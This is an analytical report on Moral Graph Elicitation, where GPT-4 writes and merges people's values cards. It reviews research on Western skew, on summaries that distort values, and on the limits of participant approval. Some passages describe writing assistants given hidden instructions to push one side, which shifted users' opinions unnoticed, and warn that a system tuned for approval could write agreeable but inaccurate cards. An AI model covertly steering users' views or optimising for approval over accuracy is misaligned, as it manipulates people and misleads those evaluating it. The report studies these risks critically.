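How broadly the model describes the value also matters. "Caring for My Mother" could become "Family Loyalty" or just "Caring for Others". Klingefjord and colleagues see an advantage in a model being able to adjust how specific a card is, because a broader card can guide ChatGPT in situations that nobody discussed. But under "Caring for Others", her mother has no more claim on her than a stranger does, and she would probably reject that.

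### Can a duty fit on a card?

The card format suits some values better than others. The three cards that Klingefjord and colleagues print for "honesty" list twelve attentional policies in total, and none is an obligation, such as a duty not to lie to someone who trusts you.

The same paper compares ways to guide ChatGPT's answer to the abortion question. It lists the rule "Pro-choice" beside a criterion about encouraging the person to make her own choice without imposing any other agenda. It lists the rule "Follow the word of the religious leader" beside a criterion about helping her find people with more wisdom and life experience, who can help her get perspective. The liberal criterion means nearly the same thing as its rule, but the religious one leaves out both the religious leader and the obedience.

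The comparison suggests that someone who believes in personal choice can expect a closer fit than someone who believes in obedience. It doesn't show GPT-4 rewriting anyone's duty, because participants in the trial supplied these criteria but the researchers chose the rules to compare them with.

A card can still express a duty, because people can pay attention to what they owe. For example, "What my mother did for me" is a valid attentional policy. So the format doesn't force a model to write Card 2, and GPT-4 didn't have to turn God's law into a user's own beliefs on the Religious Adherence card. The closest evidence on whether models make such choices more often for people from some cultures than others comes from other kinds of writing.

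### Indian and American writers with the same autocomplete

In *AI Suggestions Homogenize Writing Toward Western Styles and Diminish Cultural Nuances*, Agarwal, Naaman and Vashistha (2025) randomly assigned 60 Indians and 58 Americans to write with or without suggestions from GPT-4o. The participants were recruited through Prolific, and each had lived in one country since birth. Of these, 36 Indians and 29 Americans had suggestions.

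Participants wrote at least 50 words in English on each of four topics: their favourite food, their favourite celebrity or public figure, their favourite festival or holiday, and an email asking the boss for two weeks' leave. The researchers included the email to bring out values people express without naming them. When a participant in the AI group paused, GPT-4o suggested up to ten words in grey, which the participant could accept with the tab key or ignore by typing on. The model's instructions didn't mention any culture, but its first suggestion was always pizza or sushi for the food and Christmas for the festival.

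The researchers measured how alike the essays were using the cosine similarity of the essays' embeddings, a score that is closer to 1 the more alike two texts are. They also trained a simple program to predict from an essay's embedding whether the writer was Indian or American.

| | Without suggestions | With suggestions |
|---|---|---|
| Average similarity of Indian and American essays on the same topic | 0.48 | 0.54 |
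| Correct guesses of the writer's country, all essays | 90.6% | 83.5% |
| Correct guesses, leave requests only | 82.9% | 60.0% |
| Indians who chose an Indian public figure | 13 of 24 (54%) | 16 of 36 (44%) |
| Indians who chose Christmas | 3 of 24 (12.5%) | 5 of 36 (13.9%) |
| Average time per task, Indians | 278 seconds | 180 seconds |
| Average time per task, Americans | 232 seconds | 161 seconds |

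The leave requests changed most. When people wrote them with suggestions, the program guessed correctly 60% of the time, compared with about 55% for guessing "Indian" every time. The subjects people chose to write about barely changed. The differences for public figures and Christmas are small enough to be due to chance, and Agarwal and colleagues are cautious about them.

The rise from 0.48 to 0.54 is modest, at 0.44 standard deviations. Essays also became more alike within each country, by 0.26 standard deviations for Indians and 0.33 for Americans. The significance tests overstate the certainty of these results because they treat thousands of pairs of essays as separate observations, although only 118 people wrote the essays.

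### Did the Indians move toward the Americans?

AI suggestions could make Indian and American essays more alike by shifting either group's writing toward the other's, or by shifting both toward a third style. Agarwal and colleagues therefore compared essays that one group wrote with suggestions to essays that the other wrote without them. Suggestions made Indians' writing more similar to unaided Americans' by 0.22 standard deviations, and Americans' writing more similar to unaided Indians' by 0.12. They conclude that the AI pulled Indians toward American writing more than it pulled Americans toward Indian writing.

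That conclusion may be right, but the Indian participants also used the suggestions more. About 53% of the text in their essays came from GPT-4o, compared with 42% for the Americans. If each suggestion had the same effect on everyone, the Indian participants would still have moved further. Scaling up the American figure of 0.12 in proportion to use gives about 0.15, compared with the Indian figure of 0.22, so heavier use may explain some of the gap but not all. The paper reports no test of whether the difference between 0.22 and 0.12 is statistically significant.

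Agarwal and colleagues object to correcting for heavier AI use. They argue that people in some cultures trust and rely on AI more, and that correcting for this would hide the harm. They have a point if the question is what will happen when Indians use autocomplete. But to find out whether GPT-4o's wording is itself Western, we need to separate what it contained from how much of it people accepted.

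Vocabulary gives clearer evidence of which group's writing changed. Without suggestions, Indians repeated words more than Americans did. With suggestions, this difference disappeared because the Indians' writing changed. Better grammar doesn't seem to explain the results, since the suggestions didn't significantly reduce the Indians' grammatical errors.

The researchers also read the essays for cultural detail. One Indian writer who described Diwali without AI mentioned worshipping the goddess Laxmi with family, lighting earthen lamps and worshipping cows. Another, writing with AI suggestions, described lights, sweets, family gatherings and "a time filled with happiness and warmth". This resembles the change from Card 1 to Card 2, where warm feelings replace worship. But different people wrote the two essays, and the second may be less religious.

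### Why autocomplete is only indirect evidence

Nobody in this experiment was trying to explain a value, although food, celebrities and festivals can reveal something about a culture. The leave request came closest, but the researchers measured how Indian or American the email looked, not whether it said what the writer meant. An Indian who writes a less formal email may have lost something important or just found a convenient phrase. Agarwal and colleagues cite other experiments in which suggestions changed writers' opinions, but they didn't measure opinions in their own.

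GPT-4 writes every word of a values card, which could make the skew worse than in autocomplete, where people write the text themselves and can ignore the model's suggestions, as they did with almost 88% of them. But GPT-4 writes the card after a whole conversation, while autocomplete suggested pizza to people who had typed almost nothing. In a preliminary test, GPT-4o switched to Indian suggestions once the text gave it an Indian context. A card for someone who has talked at length about her mother and her God may therefore be less Western than the first autocomplete suggestions.

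Of the 60 Indian participants, 59 reported speaking English, 85% had a university degree and 72% were men, so they don't represent most Indians. They also did paid online work on a platform that operates mostly in the West, so they may know American culture unusually well. The Indians and Americans still differed significantly on eight of ten values in a questionnaire. The effect could be larger for someone with less experience of American culture, or different for someone writing in Hindi or Tamil. Because the study compared only India and the United States, it can't distinguish a pull toward the West from a pull toward the United States.

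### GPT-3 and the Australian gun law

Summarising a text is closer to writing a card, because in both cases the model works from values that somebody else has already expressed. In 2021, Johnson and colleagues tested a version of GPT-3 that no longer exists. They chose laws, speeches and philosophical texts that they knew from their own cultures, and asked the model for a short summary or a version for a second grader. They gave it each English text six times.

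One text was the opening of Australia's firearms policy, adopted after a gunman killed 35 people in 1996. It describes owning a gun as "a privilege that is conditional on the overriding need to ensure public safety". One summary instead treated gun ownership as a right and the policy as a threat to individuals. It called the policy the first step toward confiscating all firearms and ending the right to self-defence, and urged Australians to tell their representatives to vote against it.

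Only one of the six summaries did this. Four kept the original value reasonably well, and one blamed the Greens, an Australian political party. Summaries of other texts kept the original values less often. Of 12 summaries of a French government text on secularism, only one kept its view of secularism as a source of unity and freedom. About half of the 20 summaries of Angela Merkel's speech on refugees changed its values.

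Johnson and colleagues expect some readers to accuse them of cherry-picking, and reply that even a rare distortion matters if millions of people use a model. That justifies concern about one summary in six, but it doesn't show that the errors lean the same way. The researchers mostly chose texts whose values conflict with mainstream American ones, which makes drift toward American values easier to find. GPT-3 also distorted an American text, turning a speech by Malcolm X into something so toxic that the paper doesn't print it. Australia, France and Germany are also WEIRD countries, so a shift from their values to American ones isn't a Western skew as this reference defines it.

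United Nations texts changed less. The researchers judged that seven of eight summaries of a passage on women's reproductive rights, taken from a 1979 convention, kept the passage's value. The internationally agreed wording may have helped, but the passage was also about a person's right to choose, which a model with a liberal leaning would be unlikely to change.

Even for texts the researchers count as stable, the summaries kept the general subject better than the obligations. The convention gives men and women the same right to decide "freely and responsibly" how many children to have, but none of the eight printed summaries mentions responsibility. A UNESCO text on AI and the environment says that everyone involved must comply with the law. None of the seven printed excerpts from its summaries mentions the law, and one says only that the future of AI is bright but has its challenges.

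### Do newer models flatten moral views?

MGE often elicits a story from participants and then infers the value in it. *Lessons Without Borders?* (Wu and Piper, 2026) tested newer models on a similar task. Wu and Piper took one novel from each of 14 countries, translated a plot summary of each into 14 languages, and collected 588 answers from speakers of those languages about the moral of each story. GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Flash and five smaller models then answered as if they were native speakers from the same countries.

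On average, the story morals GPT-4o and Gemini wrote were closer to a person's moral than another person's moral in the same language was. But the models' morals varied much less across languages than people's did. For one story, GPT-4o used the word "justice" in its moral in 12 of the 14 languages. The models also concentrated on popular values such as security and benevolence, and mentioned power, achievement and pleasure less often than people did.

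This is evidence of compression, but most of the lost variety may be personal rather than cultural. The morals people wrote had an average similarity of 0.42 across languages, and only about 0.01 more within the same language. Two readers in Egypt disagreed almost as much as one in Egypt and one in Korea. A single model's 14 answers would probably vary less than 14 people's, even if the model had perfect knowledge of their cultures. Wu and Piper didn't test whether the models' morals moved toward Western ones.

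Readers still preferred GPT-4o's morals to those written by people, including people from their own country. A values card could likewise appeal to participants because it states a familiar value clearly, even if it leaves out what was unusual about their own values.

Models also tend to under-represent minority positions when they summarise many people's opinions. *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* (2025) found this when it tested 18 models on 3,000 opinions about ten public questions. A values card describes only one person, but it could still leave out a reason that few people give. For example, if few people in the model's training text explain their choices by their brothers' reputation, the model may leave out that reason first.

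Common automatic checks could miss such changes. *Fair Representation in Parliamentary Summaries* (2025) notes that a summary can turn a speaker's opposition into support and still score well on standard measures if the rest of the content is right. Earlier research cited in *Faithful Summarisation under Disagreement via Belief-Level Aggregation* (2026) found that minority views can also disappear from a summary without making it much less similar in meaning to the original.

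In an extreme case described by Johnson and colleagues, GPT-3 was asked in French to summarise a passage by Simone de Beauvoir and repeated it almost word for word, but added the negation "ne". A woman who freely submits to a man became one who does not. A measure of similarity between a transcript and a card could miss this kind of change and give a high score to a card that turns "I must" into "I may".

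Not every study finds a large effect of culture or language. Wu and Piper compared the morals people drew from stories read in the original language and in translation, and found no significant difference in how similar those morals were. This is mildly encouraging for anyone who wants to translate interviews, but the study used human readers and short plot summaries.

*Untangling Input Language from Reasoning Language* (2026) reports that models ranked moral priorities in much the same order when the language of a story or of their reasoning changed, with an average correlation of 0.88. The severity of their judgements did change. These models were judging stories, not recording anyone's values. If the same pattern held for values cards, the woman's duty to her mother might stay at the top of her card in every language but sound more like a preference in some of them.

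## Does a participant's approval show that the value is theirs?

If a model misdescribes what people value, they may notice and say so. Participants in the MGE trial could object to their card before it entered the moral graph, and most were happy with the result. This is probably the best reply to the worry about a Western skew, because even if GPT-4 leans Western, a participant in Lagos could catch a distortion by reading her own card.

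The reply depends on people rejecting cards that misdescribe them. Klingefjord and colleagues measured how many participants approved their cards, but not how many would also have approved an inaccurate one.

### What the trial's participants approved

| Share of participants | What they did or agreed with | What this leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| 97% | Ended up with a values card | Whether they accepted it without reservations |
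| 95% | Felt that the card representing them after merging did so well | Whether they would have preferred the card from their own interview |
| 89.1% | Felt well represented by the process | Which part of the process they had in mind |
| 89% | Thought the outcome was fair | Whether they agreed with it |
| 75.2% | Gained respect for the other participants | Whether they saw an accurate picture of them |
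| 70.3% | Learned something about other people's values | Whether what they learned was true |

The 97% figure measures completion rather than approval, and it presumably includes the Christian participant, who accepted her card only for fellow Christians. The follow-up survey could also miss reservations like hers, because the researchers counted any answer of 4 or 5 out of 5 as agreement. One of its questions was "Did the values you submitted and voted for express what you care about?" A participant who agreed could have been thinking of their own card, other people's cards or both.

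Some results do support the researchers. They considered whether people with strong ideological views would feel the process was trying to convert them, but participants whose opening messages were more ideological felt just as well represented as the others. This is reassuring, though nearly everyone felt well represented, so there was little variation to explain. MGE also scored higher than both Pol.is exercises on every question the researchers considered relevant to legitimacy. Pol.is participants voted on comments and had no cards, so the comparison shows that people liked MGE better, not that its cards were accurate.

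Klingefjord and colleagues think they could raise the 95% to 99%, for example by using the approval data to adjust the embeddings that find similar cards. That might well improve the matches, but it would also make approval less useful as a check, because a system tuned for approval could get better at writing agreeable cards without getting better at describing people.

### Two versions of the 89%

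According to the main text, the researchers showed participants their own value and two neighbouring values from the graph, one that others had voted wiser and one they had voted less wise. They asked whether the participant's value had ended up in a fair position, and 89% agreed. According to an appendix, they asked people with a "less wise value" whether they endorsed the winning value over their own, and in 89% of cases they did.

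The claim that participants found the outcome fair is different from the claim that they thought the winning value was wiser. The Christian participant could think it fair for Religious Adherence to rank below a card about personal conscience, because most voters preferred that card, without believing it was wiser. The two claims also seem to cover different groups, since the appendix includes only people whose value lost.

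The appendix refers back to the main text for its figure, so both passages probably describe the same question. The main text explains the procedure in more detail, so it is safer to assume the question was about fairness. Even so, participants judged only the position of one of the 85 values relative to two others. The abstract claims more than that when it says 89% thought the final moral graph was fair.

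The authors also rely on the stronger version. They write that participants "retroactively endorsed" values that others considered wiser, and infer that people could evaluate the moral reasoning of an AI system more capable than they are. That inference would not follow if participants had only agreed that the ranking was fair.

### Why would someone approve a skewed card?

A card can be true but incomplete. The woman who looks after her mother out of duty probably also loves her. If she got a card about tenderness and closeness, she could honestly say that it represented her well. Asking her how well the card fits doesn't prompt her to say what it leaves out.

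People may also approve a card to be polite or to end the conversation. Objecting could prolong it, as happened with the Christian participant. The trial doesn't show how many people approved a card for these reasons, and the number could be higher where contradicting an interviewer is rude.

A fluent draft can also become an anchor, a starting point that people adjust too little. In an experiment from *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, participants judged whether a set of 12 faces looked more sad or more happy, then saw a biased algorithm's answer and could change their own. They changed it 33% of the time when the algorithm disagreed with them, but only 0.3% of the time when it agreed. These participants had already given an answer, whereas MGE's participants had not written a card of their own before they saw one, so they were less committed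 to a view of their own.

Finally, participants had no other card to compare theirs with, not even GPT-4's own draft if it matched an existing card. In the test of whether values generalise, they chose from six cards and picked only about 38% of them, although the system had selected cards similar to their own. That test asked which cards would be wise to apply, not which ones represented them, so the 38% and the 95% aren't directly comparable. But it shows that the same people could be selective when they had alternatives.

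### Experiments with opinionated writing assistants

People can adopt a model's opinion without noticing that it has one. For *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023) asked 1,506 Americans to write at least five sentences on whether social media is good for society. A control group of 507 wrote without help. The others saw suggestions from GPT-3, which had hidden instructions to argue that social media is good (508 people) or bad (491). They could accept the suggestions word by word or ignore them. Another 500 people then judged the opinion in each sentence.

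Participants with an assistant were about twice as likely as the control group to argue the assistant's side in any given sentence. This happened even though they wrote, on average, 63% of their sentences entirely by themselves, and about a quarter of them accepted no suggestions.

Haste explains part of the effect. On a scale from −1 (bad for society) to 1 (good), people who finished in under 160 seconds differed from the control group by 0.38 points. Those who took four to six minutes still differed by 0.20.

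Their opinions in a later survey shifted too, though less. In the control group, 35% said social media was good for society, compared with 45% of those whose assistant had argued for it. The shifts were 0.22 standard deviations for the positive assistant and 0.19 for the negative one. The survey came in the same session, so it can't show whether the change lasted.

Few participants noticed the slant. Only 10% of those who already agreed with the assistant said that its suggestions were not balanced and reasonable. Among those who disagreed with it, 30% said so, but more than half still called the suggestions balanced. The participants who disagreed had more reason to object to the assistant's influence, but only about 20% of them thought it had influenced their argument, compared with 34% of those who agreed.

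*Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users’ Attitudes on Societal Issues* (Sterling Williams-Ceci and colleagues, *Science Advances*, March 2026) extends this work to more divisive topics, including the death penalty. In two preregistered experiments with 2,582 people, participants' attitudes again moved toward the assistant's position, and most were unaware of it. The news site Particle.news reports in *Biased AI Autocomplete Can Shift Opinions, Peer-Reviewed Study Finds* that the shift was about half a point on a five-point scale, even among people who didn't accept the suggested text. Digital Watch's *Biased AI suggestions shift societal attitudes* adds that the suggestions moved opinions more than ready-made arguments did. That would suggest that people are influenced by writing with the assistant, not just by the information it supplies.

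Williams-Ceci and colleagues also tried warning people about the bias, before or after they wrote. Mor Naaman, the senior author, told Scientific American that "nothing helped". So a general warning to MGE's participants that GPT-4 may be biased might achieve little.

These experiments show that people can be influenced and still approve of the result, but not that GPT-4 influenced anyone in the MGE trial. The researchers made their assistants one-sided. In Jakesch and colleagues' study, 86% of the full sentences GPT-3 suggested supported the intended view. A model that only leans Western would probably influence people less, though Agarwal's experiment with Indian writers found an effect without instructing the model to favor a view. On the other hand, people using a writing assistant write most of the text themselves, while MGE's participants react to a card that GPT-4 has already finished.

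### Judging values that a model found in a month of chats

*AI and My Values* (Yun, Su and Wang, 2026) is the closest study to MGE's approval question. Twenty people in their twenties, with 15 cultural identities between them, chatted for about a month with a bot called Day, which was instructed to behave like a curious friend. The instructions didn't mention values. Participants also completed a 57-question survey that measures 19 values, such as tradition, achievement and self-direction. In a two-hour interview, they then examined what a model had inferred about them from the chats.

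Eighteen of the 20 participants agreed that a graph built from their conversations accurately represented their values, with an average rating of 3.95 out of 5. But when they later compared two unlabelled charts of their values, one based on their survey answers and one on the model's inferences, 15 of the 20 preferred the survey chart. If people had chosen at random, a split at least this uneven would occur about 4% of the time. The graph differs from the charts because it mainly shows topics of conversation. Still, a researcher who asked only the first question would have reported 90% approval and missed that most participants preferred the survey chart to the model's.

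The survey isn't a perfect record either. One participant realised that she had misread some questions, another said that Koreans like her tend to pick answers in the middle, and both preferred the model's chart.

Yun and colleagues also measured how much people approve of descriptions that should be wrong, which MGE's trial didn't. A model answered five questions in each participant's place, and the participant rated four unlabelled versions from 1 ("not like me at all") to 6 ("very much like me"). The table shows the average ratings.

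| What the model based its answer on | Wealth and responsibility | Community or individual freedom | Questions the participant wrote |
|---|---|---|---|
| The participant's chats | 4.80 | 4.95 | 4.83 |
| The participant's survey scores | 4.85 | 4.50 | 4.62 |
| Random values | 3.55 | 3.35 | 3.70 |
| The opposite of the participant's values | 2.85 | 3.10 | 2.27 |

Participants could clearly tell the versions apart, so their approval is some evidence that a value is theirs. But answers based on random values scored above 3 ("a little like me"), partly because they were pleasant and general. Participants were also better at rejecting their opposites on personal questions than on the question about community and freedom, and that question is closer to what a Western skew would affect.

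The model overestimated how much participants valued self-direction and underestimated how much they valued tradition, as one would expect from a Western skew. But it may just have had too little information, because only 6% of the topics it extracted concerned culture. Yun and colleagues found that it sometimes assumed participants didn't care about a subject because they hadn't mentioned it. They don't report whether the errors were larger for participants from non-Western backgrounds.

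One participant, a Chinese doctoral student, rated living in a secure and stable country 5 out of 6 in the survey. The model gave it 2 because he had never mentioned the subject. After reading the model's explanation, he said, "Wait, this one is really true. I just don't think about it." His approval doesn't show whether he learned something about himself or, as Yun and colleagues suspect, a fluent explanation talked him out of his own view.

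Other participants caught mistakes. One laughed when the model cited his cheap kebab lunch as evidence that he didn't care about wealth. He could dismiss the inference because he could see the evidence for it and compare it with his own survey answer. MGE's participants had no list of the remarks behind each line of their card, and no earlier description of their own to compare it with.

### Approval tests that people could fail

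Approval is good evidence only if people withhold it from wrong cards. Suppose half of all cards describe their participants correctly, and 95% of people approve a correct card. If 80% would also approve a wrong one, only 54% of the approved cards are correct, barely more than the 50% expected without asking for approval. If only 20% would approve a wrong one, the share rises to 83%. Researchers could estimate how often people approve wrong cards by showing some participants a stranger's card, or their own card with one reason replaced by a plausible reason they never gave, and explaining the change afterwards.

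A blind choice between cards by different mediators would test for a Western skew more directly. GPT-4 and a model trained mainly on Chinese data could each write a card from the same transcript, as could a trained interviewer from the participant's country. If Nigerians chose the local interviewer's card much more often than Americans chose an American interviewer's card, GPT-4 would probably be serving Nigerians worse. The cards would need to be similar in length and polish, since people may prefer the better-written one, as readers did when they favoured GPT-4o's story morals. Participants should also be able to reject every card, because a forced choice would only find the least bad one, and no card could recover a reason that the interview never brought up.

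Choosing between cards also avoids a problem with comparing satisfaction scores across countries. If Koreans do tend to pick the middle of a scale, a lower average in Seoul than in Chicago might reflect that habit rather than how well the cards describe people.

Participants could also write a few sentences about what matters to them before seeing any card, then say what the card leaves out. Yun and colleagues recommend linking a model's claims to the chat messages behind them and showing reasons for and against each claim. The participant's own words are probably safer evidence for a card than the model's explanation, which can persuade people even when it is wrong. If the card quoted those words beside each value, the woman who talked about her duty to her mother would see "tenderness" with none of her own words beside it.

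## What is lost when a model merges similar values?

People rarely describe the same value in the same words, so MGE has to identify which cards express the same one. Roughly 485 participants finished with a card, and without merging, those cards would have formed more than 117,000 possible pairs, far too many for 1,500 votes to cover. Klingefjord and colleagues also want to know which group of people holds each value, because they think a legitimate target requires it. The Meaning Alignment Institute claims that with values cards, "we can tell when two people have the same value".

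If the 85 values in the final graph include every canonical card, about 400 participants ended up with a card that GPT-4 first wrote for somebody else.

### How MGE merges cards

The pool of canonical cards starts empty. The system compares each new draft with the cards in the pool, first by the embeddings of their attentional policies and then with a prompted language model. If the draft matches a canonical card, the participant sees that card instead; otherwise, the draft joins the pool.

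The model should merge two cards only if all of the following are true:

- Someone told to follow one card's policies would pay attention to exactly the same things as someone told to follow the other's.
- A person who produced one card would feel that the other fully captures what they care about.
- The cards have roughly the same level of detail.
- Both people would regard any difference between the policies as an oversight, and would agree to update both cards to match.

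Two people seldom pay attention to exactly the same things, so a model that applied these strict criteria literally would probably merge few cards. If the model merged about 400 of 485, either it applied the criteria loosely or GPT-4 had already written very similar cards for different people. Apart from the 95% approval rate, the paper reports no check on whether the merges were right.

The second and fourth criteria require the model to predict what two people would say, but the system asks only the later participant. The person whose card became canonical never learns that it now also represents others. The fourth criterion also assumes that both cards could change, yet the published procedure has no step for updating the canonical card. Klingefjord and colleagues don't explain what happens when a participant says the canonical card fits badly.

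### Why the order of arrival matters

Suppose Amina tells the interviewer that she consults her family's elders, and Beth says she seeks advice from wise people. GPT-4 writes a card for each, and the model labels the two cards as a match.

If Beth came first, Amina sees the card "Seek advice from wise people". She can honestly approve it, because she thinks her elders are wise. But the card leaves out that she also consults them because they are her elders. A wise stranger can't take their place, and she has to ask even a foolish uncle.

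If Amina came first, Beth sees "Consult the elders of my family" and will probably object, because the wisest person she knows is a former teacher. If the system then adds Beth's card to the pool, the same two people produce two canonical cards instead of one.

People with a specific value can accept a broad card as true, but people with a broad value are more likely to reject a specific one, so approval protects Beth better than Amina. The criterion about detail should prevent this merge, but only if the model treats a family elder's authority as more than an example of wisdom. If it doesn't, voters can't correct the mistake, because MGE writes stories and collects votes only for canonical cards.

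Order can matter even if everyone accepts the card they see. Suppose a third participant, Carl, would talk to a trained counsellor. The model classifies Beth's card as similar to both Amina's and Carl's, but doesn't classify Amina's and Carl's as similar to each other.

| Order of arrival | Canonical cards | People each card represents |
|---|---|---|
| Beth, Amina, Carl | Wise people | 3 |
| Amina, Beth, Carl | Family elders; counsellor | 2 and 1 |
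| Carl, Beth, Amina | Counsellor; family elders | 2 and 1 |

The three people hold the same values in every row, but the most popular value changes. This could affect the trial's finding about expertise. The 60 participants with relevant experience of abortion produced 20 distinct values, presumably after merging, and the most common was Informed Autonomy. If the order of arrival had been different, that card might have represented fewer of them or been worded differently.

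### Adding another country to an American pool

*OpenAI x DFT Early Results*, the first account of the trial, describes the goal as one model that people all around the world can consider wise. If researchers pursued that goal by keeping the 85 American cards and interviewing 500 Nigerians, every Nigerian whose draft matched an American card would see the American wording, but no American from the first trial would see a Nigerian one. Amina would always come after Beth, because the American trial already produced a value close to Beth's, a criterion about finding people with more wisdom and life experience.

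This would skew the record toward American wording even if the model had no Western leaning, and even if careful human editors did the merging. If the researchers had started in Nigeria, the same procedure would have pushed Americans toward Nigerian wording.

If 400 of the 500 Nigerian cards matched American ones, the graph would also seem to show that the two countries share most of their values, as the method's inventors hope. Starting with an empty pool in each country would at least preserve both sets of wording. But someone would still have to decide which Nigerian and American cards match in order to produce a single graph.

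### False merging and false splitting

A system that looks for matching cards can treat different values as one (false merging), which hides the difference between them, or treat one value as several (false splitting), which divides its support.

For example, the Religious Adherence card is about following "the user's religious beliefs", without naming a religion. A Muslim who wants ChatGPT to help Muslims follow Islam could easily match it. The card would then represent both him and the Christian participant who refused to let it apply to Muslims, and the graph would count them as agreeing.

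False splitting is a bigger problem for values that few people hold. If 40 people value duty to their elders but the system keeps four versions of that value, each version represents only ten of them. The four cards split votes that could have gone to one, and some comparisons may not get enough votes to count.

The simplest way to merge cards would be to set a threshold and merge every pair whose similarity score reaches it. A higher threshold generally produces fewer false merges, where cards that express different values are combined, but more false splits, where cards that express the same value are kept apart.

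| Merge if similarity is at least | False merges | False splits |
|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 20 of 50 | 5 of 50 |
| 0.85 | 8 of 50 | 15 of 50 |
| 0.90 | 2 of 50 | 30 of 50 |

The right threshold for merging depends on whether it is worse to merge too much or too little. People reading the graph can spot two nearly identical cards and combine them, but they can't spot a value that merging has removed. That is a reason to prefer a high threshold when adding a new country.

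A threshold that works in one language may not work across two. If translation lowered every score by 0.05, a threshold of 0.85 would behave like 0.90 does in the table, and false splits would double from 15 to 30.

In MGE, the prompted model can reject a misleading candidate that the embedding search finds. But if the search misses a card that expresses the same value, the model never evaluates it, and the value stays split across separate cards.

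### What embeddings treat as similar

No published study appears to have tested merging in value elicitation, so the evidence comes from related tasks.

*Embeddings for Preferences, Not Semantics* (Blair, Procaccia and Tambe, 2026) gives an example in which no similarity threshold would merge only the statements that agree. The first statement says that something should be legal because religion has no place in politics. A second changes a few words to argue for a ban because religion does have a place, and its similarity to the first is 0.87. A third supports the first view in different words but scores only 0.82. A threshold of 0.80 would merge both with the first, 0.85 would merge only the one that disagrees, and 0.90 would merge neither.

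The researchers had GPT-4o create 875 sets like this from what real participants had written. Four embedding models gave the higher score to the statement with the same opinion only 6% to 48% of the time, when guessing would give 50%. The models did better at predicting which of two real statements a participant preferred, averaging 58% to 65% accuracy across 11 datasets. Blair and colleagues suggest this is because people who agree often use similar words, so embeddings can seem to detect agreement when they mostly detect wording.

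That connection may well be weaker between cultures, where people can use different words for the same duty, or the same word, such as "respect", for different duties. Values cards may avoid some of these problems because they rarely argue for or against anything. But GPT-4 writes all the cards in the same format, and their policies often begin with stock words such as "moments" or "opportunities". This could make different values look more alike.

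Embedding models also measure similarity differently from people. Rystrøm, Burgos-Thorsen and colleagues (2026), in *Grounding Text Embeddings in Stakeholder Associations*, had six Danish experts arrange policy statements on a canvas, 20 at a time, with similar ones close together. The researchers then tested whether embedding models matched the experts on which of two statements was closer to a third. The models were 18 to 27 percentage points less reliable than the experts. Models that matched the experts less closely also tended to group the statements less well, which is relevant because merging is a form of grouping.

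A second study, in English, found a 16-point gap, so the problem isn't limited to Danish. But five of the six Danish experts worked at the same think tank, and other Danes might have arranged the statements differently.

### Moral concepts in other languages

A model can pull concepts in other languages toward English ones. Havaldar, Rai and colleagues (2023), in *Multilingual Language Models are not Multicultural*, measured how far each of 271 emotions was from the others in a model's embeddings. They compared the pattern in English with the patterns in Spanish, Chinese and Japanese. The average correlation between English and Japanese was 0.06 when each language had its own model, but 0.49 in a single model trained on many languages. The correlation between English and Spanish rose from 0.22 to 0.63.

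If the same happened with values, a Japanese card about shame might match an American one even though the two participants meant different things. But the separate models also had different training data, which could explain some of the low correlations. The researchers translated the emotion phrases from English, so they didn't test concepts that Japanese speakers had put in their own words.

A model can also fail to merge values that are the same. *Speaking Multiple Languages Affects the Moral Bias of Language Models* (2022) notes that sentences with the same meaning should have similar embeddings in every language, but that this is hard to achieve in practice. A Hausa card and an English card could therefore remain separate even if their authors would recognise them as the same value.

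More encouragingly, Skórski (2026), in *Moral Semantics Survive Machine Translation*, had Claude translate about 50,000 social media posts from English into Polish. The originals and translations had an average similarity of 0.89, and programs trained to detect five broad moral concerns, such as care and authority, worked almost as well in Polish as in English. Slang and culturally loaded expressions translated less well.

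This suggests that translation doesn't erase the general moral subject of a text. It is weaker evidence about finer differences, because a translation of "consult the elders of my family" could drop the family and still be about authority. The posts were also written in English, so the study can't show whether moral ideas first expressed in Polish would be preserved in translation into English.

### How models sort interviews

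Social scientists assign passages to categories when they code an interview. MGE's model does something similar when it decides whether a new card belongs with an existing one.

In *Using Large Language Models for Qualitative Analysis can Introduce Serious Bias* (Ashwin, Chhabra and Rao, 2023), ChatGPT and two Llama 2 models coded interviews with Rohingya refugees and their Bangladeshi hosts about their hopes for their children. Sociologists had already coded 789 of the interviews, using categories such as religious and secular aspirations. The models' errors varied with the interviewees' characteristics, which could distort comparisons between groups. Simpler programs trained on the sociologists' codes made fewer errors and introduced less bias.

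Merging could therefore have a high error rate for some groups even if its overall error rate is low. But Ashwin and colleagues tested old models on machine translations, and errors can differ between groups without favouring Western values.

In *Can LLMs Capture Expert Uncertainty?*, Kostina, Dikaiakos and colleagues (2026) had four models identify the three most prominent of ten basic values in each of 12 long interviews from China. The best model chose the three values almost as well as the experts, but was worse at ranking them. All four models chose security more often than the experts did. On the map of world cultures, societies at the opposite end from self-expression typically emphasize security, so this error might make Chinese participants seem less Western than they are. It could still cause false merging if a model put people with different concerns under the same heading.

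Running the model again wouldn't necessarily reveal that it had merged distinct values. In *When Qualitative Research Meets Large Language Model* (2024), different versions of a model agreed strongly with one another (0.87 out of 1) but only moderately with human coders. Models can also make too many distinctions. One group of researchers in *LLM-Assisted Thematic Analysis* (2025) complained that models often produce a massive number of codes.

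Human coders are also an imperfect standard. The six experts in Kostina and colleagues' study had an agreement score of only 0.39, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. It may therefore be unclear whether some pairs of cards match. MGE still has to merge each pair or keep the cards separate, and the finished graph doesn't show which decisions were close.

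## Do model-written stories decide which value looks wiser?

GPT-4 writes every part of each upgrade story that MGE's participants vote on, including what went wrong under the old value and what went right under the new one. If GPT-4 can make almost any change look like progress, the arrows in the moral graph partly reflect which changes it happened to write about.

### From discipline to curiosity, and back

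Once a prompt has grouped related cards, GPT-4 takes two of them and works through these steps:

1. It names something meaningful that both values are really about.
2. It states what the person came to understand about the first value, given that shared purpose.
3. It explains how the attentional policies on the first card changed.
4. It turns the result into a first-person story.

Participants never see the first three steps.

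Klingefjord and colleagues designed these steps so that a value counts as wiser only if it serves the same good better. This excludes a "shift in focus", in which someone decides that a different good matters more. They write that moving from igniting curiosity to fostering a healthy family environment would be such a shift, because each is important in its own way. The first step therefore has a lot of influence, because the shared purpose sets the standard for comparing the two values.

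The paper shows all the steps for one pair, which comes from the question about a ten-year-old who won't do his homework. The table paraphrases those steps beside a reverse version, invented for this report using the same template.

| Step | Discipline to curiosity (GPT-4) | Curiosity to discipline (invented) |
|---|---|---|
| Shared purpose | Achievement and personal growth | Achievement and personal growth |
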